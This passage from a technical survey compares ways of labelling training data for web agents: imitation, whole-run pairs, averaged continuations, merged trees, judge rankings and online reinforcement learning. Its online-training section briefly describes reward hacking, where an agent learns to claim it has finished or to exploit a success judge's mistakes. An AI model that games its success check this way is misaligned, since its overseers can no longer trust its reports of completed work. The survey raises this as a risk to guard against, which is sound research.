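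A prediction could also help the judge recognize valid alternatives. In the camera shop, a prediction that "Cameras" opens a list with several Sony models would justify rating it as highly as the search box. But training on the existing labels still teaches the judge to prefer the recorded action, and the benchmark marks it wrong when it doesn't.

### How false negatives cap the scores

Suppose a share $f$ of the rejected actions in a test are exactly as good as the recorded one. A perfect judge can only guess on these pairs. Its pairwise accuracy is then $1-f/2$, and if the ties and guesses are independent, the recorded action beats all four rejected ones with probability

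$$\left(1-\frac{f}{2}\right)^4$$

If the rejected actions are better than the recorded one rather than equal to it, the perfect judge always disagrees with the labels on those pairs, and the limit falls to $(1-f)^4$.

| Share of false negatives | Pairwise limit, ties | Best-of-N limit, ties | Best-of-N limit, reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 90% | 81% |
| 12% | 94% | 78% | 60% |
| 30% | 85% | 52% | 24% |

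The 12% and 30% shares are for the audited training sets. Reviewers cleaned WebPRMBench by hand, so its share should be lower, but the exact figure is unknown.

The WebArena part might have such a limit. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, WebArbiter, SurfPRM, the judge with predicted pages and even the untrained Qwen3.5-9B all score between 68.7% and 71.6%, a difference of only six steps out of 201. Such different judges could score about the same because the remaining steps are labeled wrong or are hard for all of them.

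The pairwise scores suggest that scattered ties aren't the main cause. Ties in 16% of the pairs would limit best-of-N accuracy to about 72% but would still allow 92% pairwise accuracy, and GPT-5 reaches only 84.8%. On the steps it gets wrong, GPT-5 prefers an average of 2.1 of the four rejected actions to the recorded one. If scattered ties were the only problem, a perfect judge would prefer only about 1.1 on the steps it got wrong. When a judge prefers several alternatives to the recorded action, the recorded action may be a poor choice. It may be a shortcut that makes sense only to someone who already knows the site, which the shortest-path rule would sometimes select. GPT-5 may also have misunderstood the task. If the judges' individual verdicts were public, we could check whether they all get the same steps wrong, and people could then review those steps first.

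A different scoring scale would avoid part of the problem. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test for agents that use text-based tools, grades each step as +1, 0 or −1, where 0 means a neutral or exploratory step. It doesn't cover web browsing, but a web benchmark could use the same scale to avoid forcing a choice between equally good actions.

High scores don't prove that the labels are clean, because some rejected actions may be as good as the chosen one. A WebArbiter model based on Qwen3-4B reaches 94.7% on Mind2Web. If it guessed at random on these ties, they could make up at most about 2.7% of the rejected actions there. But a judge that has learned which of two equally good actions annotators tend to take will guess right more than half the time. It can then score higher than a perfect judge that guesses at random on ties, but the extra accuracy doesn't help an agent.

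## Comparison with other sources of training data

The preference pairs described so far need only one completed run per task, and training on the successful runs alone is even simpler. Other methods gather stronger evidence about rejected actions by trying them or having a judge compare them, but they usually require more resources.

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. An agent receives an instruction, searches, picks options such as size and colour, and buys something. A program then scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well its attributes and price match the instruction. WebShop scores below are averages of this number multiplied by 100, unless labelled as success rates.

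### Imitating successful runs

Imitation trains a policy to make each recorded action more probable by minimising $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$ over all steps of the successful runs. It uses the same positives as the preference pairs but no negatives, so it has no false negatives. If someone used the search box in the camera shop, imitation makes a click on "Cameras" less probable only because the probabilities of all actions add up to one.

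Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, trained Llama-2-7B on 1,938 WebShop demonstrations, which raised its score from 17.9 to 63.1, about the same as GPT-4's 63.2. They then had the trained agent attempt the tasks and added its successful runs to the training data, but the score rose only to 63.6.

*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score falls to 21.7 with 1,000 demonstrations. Surprisingly, halving the data removes nearly the whole gain, perhaps because the smaller dataset led to too few training updates. Two methods that let the agent practise after imitation still reached 66.7 and 67.3 from the same 1,000 demonstrations, although the agent practised on all 1,938 tasks.

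A model trained by imitation learns the detours in its examples along with the good steps, and it gets no direct information about which actions to avoid, which preference pairs can add. Training on WEPO's pairs improved on imitation by about eight points on Mind2Web, though that test scores a model on matching the annotators' actions.

### Pairs of whole runs

Song and colleagues' main method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), compares complete runs. After imitation training, the agent attempts each training task once. A program compares the attempt's final score with the demonstration's, and the higher-scoring run becomes the positive. If the scores are equal, the program drops the pair. DPO then trains the policy on the remaining pairs, and the cycle can repeat.

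ETO raised the WebShop score from 63.1 to 67.4. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of school science experiments, it raised the score from 53.0 to 65.0. A third round of training made the results worse, which Song and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a fixed set of demonstrations. The method also has to start from a competent agent. When they skipped imitation and paired the untrained model's own runs, its WebShop score fell from 17.9 to 12.5.

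The label on such a pair rests on good evidence, because both runs happened and one of them scored higher. But it applies to the whole run, while training changes the probability of each action in it. The log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so DPO's loss for a successful run $w$ and a failed run $l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a^{w}_t\mid s^{w}_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{w}_t\mid s^{w}_t)}-\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a^{l}_t\mid s^{l}_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{l}_t\mid s^{l}_t)}\right)$$

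Every action of the failed run enters the second sum with the same weight, so training makes the good actions less likely as well as the mistake. Suppose the user wants a Sony camera without extras. The demonstrator searches, opens a Sony and buys it. The agent clicks "Cameras", opens the same Sony, puts it in the cart and then adds a warranty. Only the last step was wrong, but training also makes the click on "Cameras" less likely.

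If both runs begin with the same action on the same page, that action's terms in the two sums cancel. Exact matches are rare because Song and colleagues' agents write a thought before each action, and the training treats the thought as part of the action. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO in effect assumes the agent went wrong from the first step.

In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran agents several times on the same task and looked for conflicts, where the same action on the same page is labelled good because one run succeeded and bad because another failed. They report conflict rates of 38.71% on Online-Mind2Web and 26.95% on C-WebShop, their own set of 50 tasks on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

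KTO, a relative of DPO, trains a model on single actions labelled good or bad. When each action took the label of its run, Qwen3-14B trained with KTO completed 27.1% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 26.8% without training and 31.8% after imitation learning. With separate labels for each step, the KTO-trained model completed 34.4%.

### How many attempts does a reliable label need?

Song and colleagues also tried labelling single actions. They followed a demonstration up to some step, let the agent propose the next action, and used the final score to label that action good or bad. This resembles a sampled preference pair, except that the label depends on an observed result.

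With ETO's training settings, the WebShop score collapsed to 8.3, below that of the untrained model. A learning rate ten times lower and a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy raised it to 62.8, slightly below the score from imitation alone. The paper suggests that a single final score measures an action's quality too inaccurately. The collapse also shows how sensitive DPO can be to its settings when it trains a policy on single steps.

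A more accurate estimate averages several attempts. After an action $a$, the policy continues to the end $m$ times, and the estimated value is the mean of the final rewards:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j$$

Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The table gives the chance that the estimates rank them correctly, assuming all attempts are independent.

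| Continuations per action | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 4 | 59% | 23% | 17% |
| 8 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| 16 | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| 32 | 93% | 3% | 4% |

With eight continuations, the estimates are tied or in the wrong order 28% of the time. Dropping the ties leaves about one in six labels wrong. In many real choices, the success rates are closer than this, because an agent can recover from most mistakes. With success rates of 55% and 45%, eight continuations give the wrong order 26% of the time and a tie 18% of the time.

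However, these errors are less harmful than the systematic bias of untested pairs. If two actions each lead to success half the time, eight continuations from each will still put one ahead in about 80% of cases. But each action is equally likely to come out ahead, so more data brings the learned preference closer to even.

The main obstacle is the number of attempts required. The WebPRM Collection contains 40,433 recorded and rejected actions, so running eight continuations for each would take about 323,000 attempts, or roughly 6,500 on each of its 50 websites.

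### Cheaper estimates of an action's value

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RRO*, save effort by testing fewer alternatives. Their program first estimates the value of the agent's last action. It then samples candidates for the next action one by one, estimates each one's value by averaging the results of continuations, and stops when a candidate's value is at least as high as the last action's. Such a candidate should exist, because an action's value is the average value of the next actions the policy might take, and at least one of them must match or exceed that average.

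The best candidate becomes the positive example and the worst becomes the negative. If the first candidate meets the condition, it is both the best and the worst, so that step presumably produces no pair. The program will also sometimes stop at a candidate whose continuations succeeded by luck.

With Gemma-2-2B as the policy, this method scored 62.9 on WebShop, against 48.9 for imitation and 52.3 for ETO. A version that always tested five candidates, rather than an average of 1.86, scored 61.2. The method improved on imitation, whereas Song and colleagues' single-step labels failed, but the two experiments used different base models and chose candidates differently.

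Lin and colleagues' method, QLASS, has the agent explore each task as a tree. The tree branches only in the first few steps, and the program stops expanding a branch once it leads to a final reward of zero. The value of an action is the value of the best branch that follows it:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

The immediate reward $r_t$ is zero until the purchase. Taking the maximum over branches makes sense if a later policy will choose well between them, but it overvalues an action when a branch succeeds by luck. Suppose three branches follow an action, each a single attempt with a 50% chance of success. At least one succeeds 87.5% of the time, so the action usually receives a value close to 1. Still, when Lin and colleagues used different values from the same trees to select training data, the maximum worked better than the average.

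They train a second model to predict these values and use it for reward-guided search, which raised Llama-2-7B's score on WebShop to 70.3. ETO scored 67.4, but the comparison is not quite fair because its agent does not search at run time.

Another common shortcut is to label an action good if any of its continuations succeeds. This makes little sense for an agent that can undo its mistakes. With 16 continuations, an action that leads to success only 10% of the time would be labelled good in 81% of cases.

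Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, compare this rule with temporal-difference learning, which needs no extra continuations. They sample 16 complete runs per task and train a model $M$ to predict the chance of success after each action. The last action's target is the actual outcome. Targets for earlier actions depend on how much the model's own prediction changes from one step to the next:

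$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma M(s_t,a_t)-M(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.7 after a search, the search gets credit for the difference. Each target also includes changes at later steps, weighted less the further away they are, so the outcome gradually influences the credit given to earlier actions. A second loss term trains the model to predict the changes as well as the values.

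Xi and colleagues tested the judge with Qwen2.5-3B on WebShop, in a search that keeps eight partial runs and considers eight next actions for each. The agent completed 76.0% of the tasks, compared with 46.0% after imitation alone. With a judge trained using the any-success rule, it completed 70.5%, and that judge's training data took 1.9 times as many tokens to generate. The test had only about 100 tasks, so the 5.5-point difference between the judges could be chance, though the saving in tokens is more certain.

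### Merging runs into trees

Chen and colleagues' method, TGPO, uses complete runs to obtain comparisons between actions. It merges several attempts at a task into a tree wherever two attempts reach the same state. Two states count as the same if their page addresses match after standardisation and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same effective actions since the address last changed. Where attempts then diverge, the tree has two or more actions from one state.

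Repeated attempts at one task should overlap much more than SurfPRM's runs, which each had a different task. Because the repeated attempts share a goal, a branch's distance from the goal is also measured to the right goal.

A program rewards each action for having a valid format (1 point) and for changing the page as expected, according to a vision-language model (another point). It subtracts a point for returning to an earlier state. The last part of the reward measures efficiency:

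$$R_{\text{subgoal}}=\frac{L_{\min}}{d(s_0\to s_t)+\min d(s_t\to s_{\text{goal}})}$$

Here $L_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest route, and the denominator is the number of steps taken so far plus the fewest still needed. The program multiplies this part by a factor between 2 and 5.

Suppose earlier attempts in the camera shop include a two-step route through "Cameras", a three-step route through the search box and a five-step route through "Gift cards". The efficiency rewards for the first clicks are 1, 0.67 and 0.4. With a factor of 3 on efficiency, the total rewards are 5, 4 and 3.2. TGPO would rank "Cameras" above searching, even if a person had recorded the search. It gives no credit to a route that no attempt used.

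The reward difference also determines how strongly a pair affects training. TGPO divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards in that state, and Chen and colleagues say this concentrates training on the most important decisions. But if a state has only two actions, the standard deviation is always half the difference, so every such pair gets a weight of 2, and a near-tie counts as much as a serious mistake.

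| Training | Online-Mind2Web, Qwen3-14B | C-WebShop, Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| Imitation | 31.8% | 70.3% |
| KTO, labels from whole runs | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| KTO, labels from the tree | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| DPO, labels from the tree | 34.0% | 72.1% |
| TGPO | 38.4% | 78.6% |

Tree labels improved KTO in both tests. TGPO's lead over KTO with the same labels is less clear, because one percentage point on C-WebShop equals half a task. Chen and colleagues do not describe a separate set of training tasks, and they report label conflicts for runs on both benchmarks, so the models may have been trained on the test tasks.

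*TreeCUA* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree during exploration, as agents operating desktop programs try several actions from the same state. A language model then writes a task description for each branch. If action A led to one goal and action B to another, TreeCUA-DPO makes two pairs, preferring A for the first goal and B for the second, so it needs two successful branches but no failed one.

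In this design, each action is preferred once and rejected once, so a model can't predict the preferences just by learning which actions people or samplers favour. It has to use the goal.

False negatives remain possible. For example, one branch might search for a Sony camera while the other goes through "Cameras" and ends at a Canon. Rejecting the Sony search is right if the task is to find a Canon. But if the task is to find a Sony, the "Cameras" link would also work, so rejecting it is wrong. The agent did execute the rejected action, but while pursuing a different task.

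Training on 16,000 of these pairs raised a 7B model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 34.6% to 36.6%. In six unfamiliar programs, its success rate rose from 26.7% to 30.8% (from 32 to 37 of 120 tasks). Both gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Most of the model's ability came from earlier training to imitate the explored runs, which raised its OSWorld-Verified score from 5.5% to 34.6%.

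### The difficulty with live websites

To compare two actions by their results, an agent has to start from the same state at least twice. In a simulated shop, a program can restart the task freely. Jiang and colleagues reset a virtual machine, repeat the recorded actions up to the branching point, and check that the screen looks the same as before. On a live shop, the prices, stock and search results may have changed in the meantime, and the server stores what the agent did on its last visit.

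Some actions also have permanent effects. If eight continuations each end in a purchase, the agent places eight orders, and a message sent to a seller cannot be taken back. Long training on real sites is difficult even when the actions are harmless, and Chen and colleagues list login requirements and limits on the number of requests among the obstacles. Their tree avoids restoring a page in the middle of a run, but it still requires several attempts at each task.

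Self-hosted copies such as the WebArena sites solve most of these problems for a handful of websites. On live sites, a developer could try out reversible actions, such as opening a menu, and leave purchases and messages to a judge. This would work well in the camera example, where a developer would find within two clicks that "Cameras" leads to a Sony.

*DynaWeb* (2026) replaces the site with a world model. It trains a policy mostly on simulated runs and mixes in a small share of real expert runs to keep the training stable. The simulated runs don't place real orders, but their labels are only as accurate as the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that the "Cameras" link leads to an empty page, the agent learns to avoid a link that works.

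### Candidates ranked by a model or by experts

A judge can compare alternative actions without anyone executing them. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* for agents that answer questions by querying a search engine. They keep only runs that ended in the correct answer, just as web preference pairs are built only from successful runs. At each step, they sample several possible next actions and have GPT-4o rank them.

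The judge ranks actions by three criteria: answering is better than searching again if the agent already has enough information, queries should be precise and useful, and they should not repeat earlier ones. A valid alternative can therefore rank above the recorded action, although the judge still has to put one of two equally good actions first.

In a study by Xiong and colleagues, co-authors with medical training ranked actions for some questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's rankings agreed with the co-authors' rankings 85.8% of the time. This is encouraging, but Xiong and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so it's hard to know how much of the remaining 14.2% is error.

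They also trained reward models on labels from different sources and used each model to choose the agent's actions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they used the F1 score to measure how much the agent's answers overlapped with the correct ones.

| Source of labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 55.6% |
| Continuations of each action | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o's rankings | 57.9% |

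Labels from continuations did worst, although they need the most computation. Xiong and colleagues explain that a language model often knows the answer already, so it can send a useless query and still succeed, which earns the query a good label. Web agents face the same problem on tasks that ask for a fact. It should matter less when the task is to change something on a site, because an agent can't place an order from memory.

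GPT-4o may misjudge what a link does when it ranks actions, and a reward model trained on its rankings inherits such mistakes. The more candidates an agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model overrates. On MedQA, accuracy fell from 72.8% with 15 candidates per step to 71.2% with 20, though this small drop could be due to chance.

On the general questions, rankings for 250 training examples already brought substantial gains. On MedQA, 250 examples made the agent slightly worse, but 1,000 made it better. This suggests that a modest number of expert rankings could be useful for web agents, perhaps on the steps where a model's verdicts are inconsistent.

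### Online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the policy attempts tasks, receives a reward for each run, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. It then makes new attempts, so the training data always reflects its current mistakes. WebRL and WebAgent-R1 train web agents this way, and according to Chen and colleagues, they usually do so in simulated or custom environments.

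*OpenWebRL* (2026) has GPT-4.1 judge each run from the instruction, the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the history. A run gets a positive reward only if it follows the required format and the judge labels it successful. It gets a negative reward if repeated format errors end it, and zero otherwise. To reduce the cost of judging, *OpenWebRL* also trains an 8B judge on GPT-4.1's labels for 12,500 runs.

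All actions in a run share its reward, as in ETO, so a good step in a failed run gets the wrong signal. But here the agent makes many attempts, so a useful first click will appear more often in successful runs than in failed ones, which raises its average reward. A valid alternative action also earns the reward whenever it leads to success.

The method works poorly when success is rare. If an agent completes a task 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and their outcomes provide nothing to learn from. Training can also be unstable. When Song and colleagues applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the WebShop score rose from 63.1 to 64.2, but the score on simulated household tasks fell from 60.0 to 22.1.

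The reward is also only as reliable as the success check. If the judge accepts a run because the agent says it has finished, training will encourage the agent to say so. A judge's mistake does more harm here than in a fixed dataset, because the policy can learn to trigger the mistake more often.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) branches runs during training so that final outcomes provide information about single steps. For example, the agent might make two complete attempts, then two new continuations from random points in each. If a continuation takes half as much computation as a full run on average, these six runs take as much as four separate ones. At each branching point, training favours the branch with the better outcome.

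The method was tested on question answering with search tools. Branching is easy in this setting because the program only has to restore the text of the conversation, and a search query changes nothing on the server.

Their analysis also connects this training to preference pairs. Suppose one continuation from a branching point succeeds and the other fails, and the policy gives them probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l = 1-p_w$. In the formulas that Ji and colleagues derive, the comparison within a tree and step-level DPO both change the policy in the direction

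$$w\,\big(\nabla\log p_w-\nabla\log p_l\big)$$

and differ only in the weight $w$. For the tree it is $p_w p_l$. For DPO with $\beta=1$, their formula simplifies to $p_l$. If the policy takes the successful branch only 5% of the time, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. Online training therefore learns little from good actions that the policy rarely tries. A pair from a demonstration can teach such an action straight away, which is a real advantage of recorded runs.

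A judge trained on preference pairs could in principle supply a reward for each step of online training. Zhang and colleagues left open whether WebArbiter would work in this role. The closest web study from 2026 is *OpAgent*, which trains on live sites and WebArena and combines a reward for the final outcome with rewards for the process. For agents that operate a computer, *PRO-CUA* already trains the policy with a process reward model.

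Results from other settings are mixed. Xi and colleagues used their step judge as the reward for PPO in a grid world and a crafting game, where training was more stable than with other reward models. Xiong and colleagues trained a search agent with PPO, using a reward model trained on GPT-4o's rankings, but DPO on the same rankings improved their best agent more. DPO, the simpler method, may therefore be enough when the preference pairs are good.

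*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that learns step rewards from demonstrations, without outcome rewards. The paper reports near-expert performance in simulated household tasks. Like the web pairs, these rewards depend on the demonstrator making good choices.

### Which comparisons are fair?

Three studies use the same base model and test to compare imitation, labels from whole runs and labels for single steps. The WebShop rows show scores, and the other rows show success rates.

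| Study and test | Imitation | Whole runs | Single steps | Source of the step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, WebShop | 63.1 | 67.4 | 62.8 | One final score |
| Wang and colleagues, WebShop | 48.9 | 52.3 | 62.9 | Averaged continuations |
| Chen and colleagues, Online-Mind2Web | 31.8% | 27.1% | 34.4% | Merged runs |
| Chen and colleagues, C-WebShop | 70.3% | 72.9% | 77.6% | Merged runs |

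Labels for single steps beat labels for whole runs in every row except the first, where each step label was based on one final score. This supports the idea behind preference pairs for single actions, provided the labels are good. Xiong and colleagues' result shows that running continuations doesn't guarantee good labels.

Scores from different papers are much harder to compare. Xi and colleagues' 76.0% is a success rate with extensive search, while Lin and colleagues' 70.3 is an average score with a different base model. Even the same baseline can vary between papers. Using Llama-2-7B on WebShop, Song and colleagues report 63.8 for the best of ten attempts, while Lin and colleagues report 67.9 for the best of six. More attempts should raise the score, so the two setups must differ in some other way. Lin and colleagues say they took part of their results from Song and colleagues' paper, and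 several of their other baselines, including imitation and ETO, match its figures to the decimal.

None of these comparisons includes pairs like those of Kim and colleagues or Peng and colleagues. WebArena-Lite would be a good place to add them, because researchers can reset its sites and have already tested judges trained on both kinds of pair there. They could train two agents from the same base model, one on the existing labels and one on labels from continuations of the same actions, and compare them.

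| Source of training data | Evidence behind the label | Need for a working site | Typical error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The run succeeded | Only to record runs | Copies detours | First stage of training |
| Recorded action paired with an untested one | The run succeeded and the actions differ | Only to record runs | Rejects valid alternatives | Cheap training of judges, after filtering |
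| Pairs of whole runs | Final scores of both runs | At least one new attempt per task | Penalises good steps in failed runs | Short tasks, after imitation |
| Continuations of each action | Average outcome of several attempts | Many attempts from a restored state | Chance errors and lucky guesses | Simulators, and checks on other labels |
| Runs merged into a tree | Results of different branches | Several attempts per task | Ignores routes nobody tried | Repeatable tasks without lasting effects |
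| Candidates ranked by a judge | The judge's opinion | None once the pages are on record | Repeats the judge's misconceptions | Steps that are unsafe to try out |
| Online reinforcement learning | Outcomes of the agent's own runs | Constant access to a site or simulator | Rewards runs that fool the success check | Improving an agent that already succeeds sometimes |
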